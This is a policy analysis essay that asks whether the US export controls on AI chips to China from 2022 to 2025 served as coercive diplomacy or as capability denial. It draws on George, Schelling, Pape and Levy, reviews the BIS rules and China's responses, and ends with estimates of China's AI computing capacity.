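# US AI chip export controls on China: coercive diplomacy or denial?

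## Coercive diplomacy and denial: the definitions

Export controls are rules on what a country's firms may sell abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to restrict China's access to the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence and to the machines that make such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the branch of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the main rules in four rounds:

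- October 2022: the first controls on advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment
- October 2023: the revised chip and equipment controls
- December 2024: the controls on high-bandwidth memory and further equipment
- January 2025: the AI diffusion framework

The export controls are coercive diplomacy if Washington is using access to chips to get China to stop or change something, in which case China can end the pressure by complying. They are capability denial if Washington wants China to go without the chips whatever China does, so that China can only look for another way to get them.

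### George's definition

*The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (George and Simons, 1994 edition) describes coercive diplomacy as a strategy in which a government makes a demand and backs it with a threat of punishment. The threat has to be credible and potent enough that the opponent decides complying is in its own interest. In 1971, Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, tried to explain systematically how the strategy works, and he revised his account two decades later.

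George defines coercive diplomacy fairly narrowly. The opponent must already have begun the action; a threat meant to prevent it is deterrence. The coercer must be defending an existing situation; using threats to extract something of value from a victim is blackmail. The coercer must also rely on persuasion, which George contrasts with "physically preventing him from continuing". Levy (2008), in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, describes the same contrast as one between will and capabilities. A purely military strategy removes the adversary's ability to contest the stakes, while coercive diplomacy tries to change its incentives. Levy adds that the distinction blurs over time because a state that has lost capabilities will have different incentives in the next dispute.

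Within those boundaries, the coercer can demand that the opponent stop short of its goal, undo what it has already done, or change its own government. Each demand is harder to achieve than the one before. George thinks demanding a new government stretches the concept to its limits, because the coercer's defensive purpose starts to look offensive.

An export rule can probably count as coercive diplomacy, although most of George's cases involve bombers or troops and he often writes as if the threat must be one of force. George and Simons dropped "usable military options" from their 1971 list of helpful conditions after newer cases showed that nonmilitary pressure can also coerce. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) gives the example of the 1956 Suez crisis, in which President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make Britain, France and Israel halt a military operation they had begun.

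A government using coercive diplomacy must decide what to demand, whether and how to create urgency, what punishment to threaten, and whether to offer an inducement as well. The demand matters most because it affects how hard both sides will try to get their way. A large demand strengthens the opponent's resistance even before the coercer makes a threat.

Different answers produce four variants. In an ultimatum, the coercer states a demand, a deadline and a punishment. A tacit ultimatum has the same parts but leaves at least one implicit, for instance by massing troops instead of naming a date. In the try-and-see approach, the coercer makes a demand with no explicit threat or deadline, takes a modest step, and waits to see whether that was enough. In the gradual turning of the screw, the coercer warns at the outset that pressure will rise by stages, and then raises it. A series of ever-tighter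 export rules can resemble a turning screw, but George's definition requires a demand, and the opponent has to know that meeting it will stop the tightening.

### What makes it coercive diplomacy, and what makes it work

George, Simons and their contributors compared seven American attempts. They judged two of them clear successes (Laos in 1961–62 and the Cuban missile crisis) and three clear failures (Japan in 1941, North Vietnam in 1965 and Iraq in 1990–91). Libya and Nicaragua in the 1980s came out ambiguous. From the comparison they drew eight conditions that favour success:

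1. The coercer is clear about its objective.
2. The coercer has a strong motivation to achieve it.
3. The opponent believes that the coercer cares more about the outcome than it does itself. This is asymmetry of motivation.
4. The opponent feels that it must respond soon.
5. The coercer has strong political leadership.
6. The coercer has enough support at home and abroad.
7. The opponent fears an escalation that it could not accept.
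8. The terms of settlement, meaning the conditions on which the pressure will end, are precise.

Their summary table has nine rows for the eight conditions in the text because it lists domestic and international support separately.

George and Simons identify four conditions as especially significant: asymmetry of motivation, urgency, fear of escalation and clear terms of settlement. The first three are beliefs held by the opponent, so a coercer that cares more than its opponent gains little if the opponent thinks otherwise. Precise terms matter because an opponent that gives way has to worry that the coercer will then demand more. It may want coercive assurance, a believable promise that complying will prevent or end the punishment.

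Only Laos and Cuba had all four of these conditions, and none of the other five cases clearly had more than one. The pattern is striking, but seven cases are limited evidence. Levy points out that in all seven a government had already decided to try coercion, so the comparison may miss whatever led it to try. Urgency is also an awkward condition to include because, by definition, it belongs only to the ultimatum variants. George and Simons doubt that success really requires an ultimatum, but concede that their cases can't settle whether it does.

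A policy is coercive diplomacy if it combines a demand with a threat. The eight conditions affect only whether it succeeds, so the three failures in George's set are still instances of the strategy. Likewise, the chip rules could still be coercive diplomacy even though China didn't give in. The same is true if Washington set no deadline or China cared more than the United States did, though either would make success less likely.

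Coercive diplomacy requires a demand, but an unclear one still counts. In 1965 the Johnson administration was trying to send messages to several audiences at once, and it left its demands on Hanoi "somewhat opaque", in George and Simons's words. They still classify the episode as coercive diplomacy. Unclear demands make for bad coercive diplomacy, and it can be hard for an outside observer to distinguish that from a strategy that makes no demands.

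### Denying a capability

Capability denial is meant to work whatever the opponent decides. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between brute force and coercion, or between taking what you want and making someone give it to you, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Brute force has to overcome the enemy's strength, regardless of what the enemy wants. Coercion works through the enemy's wishes and fears, so it has requirements that brute force lacks. The victim has to know what the coercer wants, the pain has to depend on what the victim does, and the victim needs some assurance that complying will avert it.

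Schelling's example of a jail applies well to trade. The same jail can be used to keep criminals out of mischief or to scare people into behaving. Authorities measure success at the first by how many people they lock up, and at the second by how few they have to lock up. Likewise, an official who wants to deny a rival some technology succeeds by blocking every shipment, while one who wants to coerce the rival would be glad to see shipments resume on the right terms.

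Schelling includes "deny access" in his list of things a country can do forcibly. Export controls don't fit this perfectly, since a government that refuses an export licence withholds its own firms' goods without using force on anyone. But Biddle stresses that coercion, unlike brute force, lets the target decide the outcome, and that distinction does apply to export controls.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reserves the word "sanctions" for measures that hurt a country's economy as a whole in order to change its political behaviour, and he gauges them by lost national income. Economic warfare weakens an economy in order to weaken the armed forces that depend on it, so he gauges it by the change in military production. A special case, the strategic embargo, withholds specific critical goods to prevent or delay improvements in an adversary's military capabilities, which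 is very nearly capability denial. Kilcrease (2026), in *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, uses "economic pressure" to cover both purposes but distinguishes pressure meant to alter a state's behaviour from pressure meant to constrain its capabilities "without an expectation of behavior change".

The main precedent is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan ran it from 1949 to 1994 to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, with an offshoot, ChinCom, for China. It was never a treaty. Members met in Paris and negotiated lists of goods that none of them would sell, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review* that compares CoCom with today's controls on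 China, traces how the lists grew. By the late 1970s American officials had shifted their focus from finished products to the know-how for designing and making them, which is much harder to classify as civilian or military.

Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that CoCom's controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The CIA found soon afterwards that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. Both judged the controls by how long they kept the Soviets behind, not by whether Moscow had given anything up, which would be the obvious test of a coercive policy.

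### Two other meanings of denial

Strategists also use the word "denial" for two kinds of persuasion, which are easy to confuse. In *Bombing to Win*, Pape (1996) distinguishes coercion by punishment, which makes holding out more painful, from coercion by denial, which convinces the opponent that its plan will fail. An opponent that accepted losses while it had some chance of winning then sees them as pointless and concedes to avoid more. Pape returns to this argument in *Hammer and Anvil*, using the case of Vietnam. American bombing from 1965 to 1968 did little to a guerrilla campaign and won no concessions. In 1972 a similar bombing campaign killed fewer civilians but helped persuade Hanoi to negotiate, because the North had by then switched to a conventional invasion that air power and the South Vietnamese army could together stop.

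Deterrence by denial applies the same reasoning before an attack begins. The defender convinces a potential attacker not to attack by persuading it that the attack would fail.

Suppose a country bans the sale of precision machine tools to a rival that is building submarines. If it only wants the submarines to be late and noisy, that is capability denial. If it hopes the rival will conclude that the submarines will never be good enough and agree to give them up, that is coercion by denial. If it had made clear before any work began that it would withhold tools from such a programme, and the rival had therefore never started, that would have been deterrence by denial. If it promises to resume sales once the rival scraps the submarines, it is using the loss of trade as a punishment, as coercive diplomacy ordinarily does.

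Pape and George disagree about how explicit the demand has to be. For Pape, coercion depends on the choice the target faces, and the coercer need not have asked for anything. He cites Italy, which surrendered in September 1943, when the Allies held only a sliver of the mainland and had not expected any Axis power to surrender unconditionally short of decisive defeat. George starts from the coercer's demand. A control with no demand attached could therefore be coercion in Pape's sense, if China gave something up because of it, but not coercive diplomacy in George's. Pape expects such coercion to be a side effect at most. To the extent that economic warfare coerces at all, he writes in the 1997 article, it does so by persuading the target that its weakened forces cannot achieve certain political goals.

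### The oil embargo of 1941

The American oil embargo on Japan is the hardest case to classify, since it cut off a vital military input, as denial does, yet George and Simons treat it as coercive diplomacy. Japan was fighting a war in China and depended heavily on American oil. The Roosevelt administration had held off on an embargo for some time, knowing that Japan might respond by seizing the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Then in late July 1941 Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state who chaired the committee handling Japan's requests, refused to grant licences for petroleum. This went against Roosevelt's decision, which he had communicated loosely, but he let the refusal stand.

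The refusal was a tacit ultimatum because Washington was also demanding that Japan leave China and abandon its bid for regional dominance. Without that demand, it would look like pure denial, because it kept oil from the Japanese military. Japan's shrinking oil supply set the deadline. Its leaders understood what the Americans wanted, and found it so humiliating that they preferred a war they knew to be very risky. They decided to attack by early December unless Washington softened its terms. In late November the administration considered a temporary compromise but restated its principles instead, and Japan then attacked Pearl Harbor.

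George and Simons attribute the failure mainly to the extreme size of the demand, but the classification depends only on whether there was a demand. Licence refusals look the same under coercive diplomacy and denial. To tell the two apart, one has to know what the government said it wanted and whether the other side could have got its licences back by doing it.

### Levy's objection

Levy accepts most of George's theory but thinks the restriction to defensive uses is a mistake, because the parties to a dispute and the scholars who study them will rarely agree on who is defending. He also cites Hitler as a counterexample. Between the Rhineland crisis and the invasion of Poland, Hitler made a series of specific and limited demands, backed each with a tacit or explicit ultimatum, and gave assurances that the latest would be the last. Apart from its aggressive purpose, this was coercive diplomacy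 as George describes it, and it worked for several years. Levy would extend the theory to offensive uses and have it predict that they are less likely to succeed, in part because people resist losses more than they pursue gains.

He seems right that the mechanism is the same whoever uses it. This matters for the chip rules because Washington can describe them as a response to China's military build-up, while Beijing can describe them as an attack on a trade that had been largely open. We would have to settle that dispute before applying George's definition, but with Levy's we can go straight to whether the rules contain any demand on China.

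## Whether the chip rules made a demand that China could meet

None of the four rules named a step China could take to regain access to the chips. BIS knew how to write a demand with a deadline, because it did so in a separate policy, aimed largely at Beijing, that it adopted on the same day as the first rule.

### October 2022: chips, tools and people

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first controls, which required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met two tests. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 by performing 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The data-transfer test singled out chips built to work together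 in large numbers, which is how developers train big AI models.

The rule also covered chip factories. Exporters needed a licence to send any item under US export jurisdiction, however ordinary, to a Chinese plant that they knew made advanced chips. BIS defined these as:

- logic chips with non-planar transistors, or at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below
- NAND flash memory with 128 layers or more
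- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or below

American citizens, residents and companies needed a licence to supply or service even entirely foreign equipment for those plants. Under new foreign direct product rules, which extend US controls to goods made abroad with American technology, a chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese customer could also need an American licence.

BIS adopted a presumption of denial for most applications, meaning it would refuse them unless there was a special reason to approve them. It made an exception for chipmaking equipment going to plants in China whose owners had their headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries, and said it would judge those applications case by case. Because the exception depended on who owned the plant, a Chinese-owned firm couldn't qualify by changing what it did with the equipment.

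BIS said that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, to speed up military decisions and to track its own citizens. Much of this concerns how China used computing, which a government can change. But BIS also objected to a capability, "the ability to produce indigenously within China" the most advanced chips. The only event BIS named that would lead it to replace the new controls was the adoption of similar ones by a multilateral export control regime. That was up to other governments, and it would have left China no better off.

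### The A100, the A800 and the October 2023 rule

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, shows how the tests worked. By Nvidia's published specifications, it performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, which is over the limit of 4,800. The chip also exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the other limit, so it needed a licence. Nvidia responded with the A800 for Chinese customers, which had the same arithmetic speed but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Because the A800 reached only one of the two limits, Nvidia could sell it without a licence.

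A year later BIS closed this gap in a revised *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It had learned that chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. BIS dropped the data-transfer test, as the National Law Review noted. (BIS said in one reply to public comments that it had kept the test, but the new control text doesn't contain it.) A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its total processing performance (TPP), an updated version of the old speed measure, reached 4,800. The A800's slower connections no longer exempted it, because its TPP was still 4,992.

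To stop buyers from replacing one big chip with several small ones, BIS also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.04. If a designer split it into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but would still need a licence because its density would be unchanged.

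For a band of less powerful data-centre chips, BIS allowed exporters to notify it and wait 25 days while government agencies considered whether to object. The band covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Exporters couldn't use this procedure for military buyers. Chips above the band still faced a presumption of denial for China. BIS also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries, mostly with a presumption of approval, because Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. A companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the controls on tools.

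A chip designer could comply by changing the chip, as Nvidia did again with the H20, but Beijing had no equivalent step. The two governments later bargained over the H20.

### December 2024: memory and more listed firms

The third round targeted the parts and tools China would need to make its own AI chips. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) reports 24 newly controlled types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software and 140 additions to the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods. BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data quickly. It created two more foreign direct product rules to cover equipment and chips made abroad.

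The official summary in Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security December 5, 2024* (2024) gives the purpose of the new foreign direct product rules as "to impair" a capability. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, describes the aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. The United States could achieve both aims without China's agreement. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers, and its exception for some high-bandwidth memory also depended on ownership. According to Thompson Hine, another law firm, the exception applied to American and certain allied companies operating in restricted countries.

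A firm can be removed from the Entity List, but BIS explained in 2022 that the committee running the list must vote unanimously to remove a firm, while a majority is enough to add one. Any improvement in behaviour would also have to come from the individual firm. China's government could not use this process to end the controls on its whole chip industry.

### January 2025: tiers, caps and model weights

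In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to export advanced AI chips to almost any country and sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies faced few limits. Most other countries each had a cap for 2025 to 2027 of a combined TPP of 790 million, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. China and other countries under US arms embargoes stayed under a presumption of denial.

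The framework also introduced the first controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The controls applied to unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The stated purpose was to let AI spread among trusted countries while keeping the most advanced systems away from adversaries. The framework included no procedure for China to move up a tier.

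The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. Companies would have had to start complying with most of it two days later. The Commerce Department argued that the framework burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The department didn't cite any Chinese concession, and the earlier controls on China remained.

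### What officials said they wanted

A diplomatic demand is unlikely to appear in a Federal Register rule. US officials could have given China their terms privately, so what they said and did outside the rules also matters.

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He said this was no longer enough, and that in fields such as advanced chips the country should keep as large a lead as possible. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) treats the speech as a preview of the October rules, and BIS later wrote that the rules were consistent with the policy Sullivan had described. That aim is hard to turn into a demand, because China could never reach a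 point where it had given Washington the largest possible lead and could expect the pressure to stop.

The timing also fits denial better. The limits on chipmaking tools took effect on 7 October 2022, the day BIS filed the rule. The limits on US persons followed on 12 October and those on chips on 21 October. A government trying to coerce China would want to give it time to reconsider before the punishment took effect. BIS wanted to avoid giving China time, and explained in 2023 that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. Sullivan's speech gave about three weeks' notice that something was coming, and Nvidia and AMD had by then disclosed government letters restricting their sales, but neither the speech nor the letters set a condition for China to meet.

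Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, visited Beijing in late August 2023. She reportedly told journalists that Chinese officials had asked her to ease the export controls and that she had refused, because the United States does not negotiate on matters of national security. The two sides agreed only to exchange information about how they enforce export controls. Her refusal is probably the strongest evidence against a private demand, because a government using coercive diplomacy would normally answer a request for relief by saying what it wanted in return. Refusing could have been a bargaining tactic, but if so, no conditions for easing the controls became public before Biden left office.

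Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reached a similar view within days of the first rule. He argued in *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* that the licence requirement was a ban in practice and that the policy amounted to "strangling with an intent to kill". It blocked AI chips, the software for designing them, the machines for making them, and the components of those machines. Allen thought the administration was also trying to push China below its existing technological level, for example by putting the 14-nanometre production line of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, out of business.

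Allen also contrasted the rules with that year's export controls on Russia, which he thought were meant to cause a recession and inflation. The chip rules had narrow targets and left most trade alone. That looks more like Pape's strategic embargo than an attempt to make China's economy suffer until its leaders gave way. Allen was interpreting the policy from outside, and "intent to kill" may be too strong for rules that largely exempted older chips. But his account of how the restrictions fit together matches their text.

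### The case for coercion

One of two decent arguments for calling the rules coercive diplomacy is that they got tighter in 2023, 2024 and 2025, much as in George's "gradual turning of the screw". But to fit George's model, the tightening would have to depend on China's conduct.

In 2023, BIS gave gaps in its own rules as its reasons. It said that chips such as the A800 were too useful and that Chinese companies were getting restricted chips through subsidiaries and data centres abroad. It also asked the public what Chinese suppliers could make, so that it could adjust the controls. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) likewise treats the December 2024 round as a repair of the previous two.

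The A800 was a legal product from an American company, so selling it to China did not evade the controls. One could still say that China was under pressure to stop evading them in other ways, but full compliance would have left it without the chips that the existing rules already barred. It is also hard to see why BIS would have kept allowing A800 sales if Beijing had frozen its nuclear build-up in early 2023.

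The other argument concerns military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between its civilian technology sector and its armed forces. BIS cited it repeatedly, and it is the nearest thing in the rules to an objectionable policy that Beijing could drop. According to CSIS, the Obama administration in 2015 stopped Intel from selling high-end chips to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but the centres kept getting them through shell companies. Allen thinks the Biden administration concluded that it could no longer separate military buyers from civilian ones. In his rough paraphrase, it told China that if China insisted on fusion, the US would have to end all sales. This seems to imply that sales could resume if China gave up fusion.

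One could reasonably infer that BIS wanted China to reform military-civil fusion, but BIS never said so. It used fusion to explain why the controls had to cover civilian buyers, and didn't say what reform would be enough or how anyone would check it. Ending fusion wouldn't have dealt with BIS's objection to China making advanced chips at all. Johnson's demands on Hanoi in 1965 were unclear too, but he wanted Hanoi to do something in return for a halt to the bombing. With the chip rules, a Chinese official who wanted to comply wouldn't have known what to offer.

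### Two real sets of conditions

Alongside the first rule, BIS adopted a policy on end-use checks, visits in which American officials confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. In China these visits need the government's cooperation, and Beijing had been delaying them. Under the policy, if a government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would put the firm on its Unverified List, which makes buying American goods harder. After another 60 days, BIS would start moving the firm to the much harsher Entity List. A firm could get off the Unverified List by passing a check. According to ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (2022), the new chip controls overshadowed this change to the Unverified List.

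China let checks go ahead. In December 2022 BIS took about 25 Chinese firms off the Unverified List after completing checks on them, and it moved nine Russian firms to the Entity List because it still couldn't check them. It removed another 27 Chinese firms in August 2023, days before Raimondo's trip. This looks like successful coercive diplomacy on a small scale. Beijing was already doing something Washington wanted stopped, the terms were precise, and firms that passed got what BIS had promised. But complying required very little of China, so it would be a mistake to expect the same method to work on its military programmes.

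The later rules set conditions for third countries too. In December 2024 BIS exempted about thirty countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from its new foreign direct product rule on chipmaking equipment. Both had adopted their own tool controls, and the exemption gave other governments a reason to do the same. The Asia Group describes such rules as forcing other nations into de facto compliance with American strategy, so the offer also carried a threat. Under the January 2025 framework, a government in the middle tier could double its chip cap by signing an agreement that aligned its export controls and technology security with Washington's.

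| | Four chip rules, towards China | End-use-check policy, towards China | 2024 and 2025 rules, towards third countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | None stated | Allow the checks | Adopt similar controls or security terms |
| Deadline | None | 60 days, then 60 more | None |
| Threat | None that depended on China's conduct | Unverified List, then Entity List | US control over their equipment exports; chip caps |
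| Inducement | None | Removal from the Unverified List | Exemption (2024); doubled cap (2025) |
| Terms of settlement | None | A successful check | Comparable controls (2024); a signed agreement (2025) |

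## The balance of motivation and China's response

If Washington had attached a demand to the chip rules, the one closest to BIS's stated reasons would have been for China to end military-civil fusion and stop trying to make the most advanced chips, in return for renewed sales. That demand would probably have failed under George's conditions, mainly because Beijing cared about its chip industry at least as much as Washington cared about holding it back.

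### What each side had at stake

American officials linked advanced chips to nuclear weapons, and Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* quotes Raimondo, who said the United States was a couple of years ahead of China and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up." These statements clearly satisfy George's condition that the coercer be strongly motivated. But for the asymmetry of motivation to exist, China's leaders would also have had to believe that the Americans cared more than they themselves did.

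Their statements suggest otherwise. According to the Chinese account, Xi Jinping told Biden by phone on 2 April 2024 that China would not "sit back and watch" if the United States insisted on depriving it of its legitimate right to development. In Lima that November, he named this right as one of four red lines, alongside Taiwan. But a leader has good reason to say such things to ward off pressure, whatever he privately thinks, so China's spending is better evidence.

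Much of that spending came before the chip rules. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* (2023) dated the turning point to April 2018, when the United States cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from American chips. ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran, and within months of the cutoff it faced bankruptcy. That November, Xi said China had to take "the road of self-reliance", and in 2020 he compared the urgency of the task to that of China's nuclear weapons programme. The state's main chip fund, the Big Fund, started with $21 billion in 2014 and received another $35 billion in 2019.

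As Levy explains, George thought a coercer could tilt the balance of motivation in its favour in two ways. It can demand only what is essential to its own vital interests and as little as possible that is vital to the opponent, and it can offer an inducement. Washington had some room to try the first. It asked for little in its policy on end-use checks and got what it asked for. It could have demanded more, such as a promise to keep American chips out of weapons laboratories, with inspections, and still left China's civilian industry alone. But a demand that China stop making advanced chips would have crossed one of Xi's red lines.

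The obvious inducement the United States could offer China was the chips themselves. Lifting a tariff gives up little of military value, but resuming sales of AI chips gives the buyer part of what the controls were meant to withhold, and the buyer keeps the chips if the deal later collapses.

Beijing would also have had to trust the offer. China's leaders had already seen Washington lift a ban when President Trump rescued ZTE in 2018 at Xi's personal request. CSIS judges that they still concluded they could never trust the United States on semiconductors.

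Levy's work on prospect theory gives a further reason to expect resistance. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the theory to explain how people choose under risk. In their account, people measure outcomes from a reference point, give more weight to losses than to equal gains, and take bigger risks to avoid losses. Coercion should therefore be harder when the target thinks its position is getting worse. Chinese companies had been buying Nvidia's best chips until autumn 2022, and CSIS thought the October rules set SMIC and other leading Chinese firms back by years. Giving up advanced chipmaking would have been another loss. Levy adds that states that lose territory don't usually adjust their reference point to the loss straight away. If the same is true of lost technology, Chinese officials would have kept treating access to the chips as something to win back.

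American officials could also see a shrinking lead as a loss, so Levy's argument doesn't prove that China cared more. It suggests that both sides would resist making concessions, which is still bad for the coercer.

### Urgency, escalation and allies

Beijing had little reason to hurry, because the chips that Chinese companies already owned kept working, whereas Japan in 1941 was using up its oil. BIS also meant to hold its performance limits constant, so that China would fall further behind each year as the rest of the world advanced. This would steadily increase the pressure on Beijing without ever forcing it to make a decision.

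Chinese officials probably did fear escalation. In the Hong Kong newspaper article *Normally bellicose China's meek response to US chip restrictions raises eyebrows* (2022), Jeffrey Moon, a former US trade official, said the Biden administration was ready to "ratchet up sanctions even more" if China hit back. This was a reason for China to hold back its retaliation, but it could do that without conceding anything.

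The controls had solid domestic support in the United States. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from late 2024, traces the controls on chipmaking tools to the first Trump administration, which persuaded the Dutch government in 2019 to cancel a licence for selling SMIC the most advanced lithography equipment. The Biden administration then expanded the controls.

Allied support was weaker. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argued for seeking it in *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply*, a January 2023 article for War on the Rocks. The October rules were unilateral, and she warned that foreign firms would have a strong commercial incentive to sell China whatever American firms no longer could. Japan and the Netherlands mattered most for chipmaking tools, because Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASML made some tools that no American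 firm did. Washington had to convince these governments that it was urgent to slow even China's commercial progress, though they worried about Chinese retaliation and their own companies' sales. She advised Washington to accept a partial deal rather than none, and to exempt countries with similar controls from the extraterritorial rules.

Japan and the Netherlands announced controls in March 2023. Two years later, in *Choking on Export Controls?*, Kilcrease called the agreement a success but only "a single tactical victory". Neither country had matched every American measure, such as the ban on citizens working in advanced Chinese plants. Such gaps weaken denial as much as they would have weakened a coercive threat, because in both cases China has another supplier.

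### What China did before January 2025

China's first reaction was mild. Officials called the October 2022 rules "sci-tech hegemony" and did little else, which surprised analysts who had watched Beijing punish Australia and Lithuania over much smaller matters. The South China Morning Post offered several explanations. The Communist Party was about to hold the congress that gave Xi a third term, and officials and chip executives may have disagreed about what to do. The most convincing explanation is that China had little leverage. It usually retaliates by closing its market, but that would have cut off chips it badly needed.

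On 12 December 2022 China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization, which was likely to take years and unlikely to succeed. Its next moves hurt more:

- On 31 March 2023 the internet regulator opened a security review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips. On 21 May it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products. China could afford this because South Korean and Chinese firms also make memory.
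- On 3 July 2023 the commerce ministry announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in radar, fibre optics and some chips. China produces most of the world's supply of both.
- On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS announced its third round of controls, the ministry banned exports of both metals to the United States.
- On 9 December 2024 the market regulator opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia over its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking company.

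These measures, which did not give China better chips, were attempts to change American policy, or at least to make the next round of controls more damaging to the United States. Xi had described the idea in April 2020, when he said that tightening foreign supply chains' dependence on China would create "powerful countermeasures and deterrent capabilities".

China's mineral ban fits George's definition of coercive diplomacy better than the American rules do. Chinese officials had made a demand to Raimondo in August 2023, and Beijing was putting pressure on American companies. But it never said it would restore the mineral trade if Washington eased the chip rules. If the ban was coercive diplomacy, it had failed by January 2025, when the Biden administration issued its fourth round of chip controls six weeks after the ban. China's much stronger controls on rare earths came later.

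Stockpiling, smuggling and subsidies, by contrast, changed what China could build. Stockpiling had begun after the ZTE ban, when Chinese firms bought so much more than they needed that chip executives spoke of "non-market demand". Chinese firms later stockpiled chipmaking tools too. In July 2024 the heads of the toolmakers ASML and ASM told investors that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought, and CSIS thinks many of the machines had not yet been installed.

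Smugglers brought finished chips into China. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, Quartz reported, a range too wide to show whether smuggling was a minor problem or a serious gap in the controls.

The subsidies took longer. In December 2022 Reuters reported a plan worth more than a trillion yuan ($143 billion), but a month later Bloomberg reported that Beijing had paused it. In May 2024 the government set up a third round of the Big Fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), more than either of the first two.

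### What China could build by late 2026

If the aim was denial, the controls should be judged by China's capability. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough starting point, using public data on about 500 systems. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the sample and China had 15%. The sample covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and Chinese owners may have become more secretive.

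China's toolmakers remained small. CSIS calculated from market data and company accounts that in 2023 they supplied 3.2% of the world's chipmaking equipment by value and 9.6% of the equipment bought in China. The research firm Bernstein put their share of the Chinese market closer to 15%. Nearly all of their equipment was for older generations of chips. These figures are now three years old and exclude toolmaking subsidiaries that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had recently set up.

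Epoch AI, a research group, provides more recent evidence on the AI chips themselves. It estimated Huawei's 2026 output from the number of chips that each of the company's memory sources could support. It then converted the chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing their processing performance with that of Nvidia's 2022 H100.

| Estimated output in 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
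| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

That gives Huawei less than 4% of Nvidia's computing output, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty range. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which BIS restricted in December 2024. About a third of the 1.5 million chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up the stockpile this year. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

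Satellite images also show the shortage. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied images of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then worked out which chips Huawei would have had available to fill them. They estimated that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and even the top of the range is only about an eighth. Comparing two sites doesn't show how much computing each country has in total.

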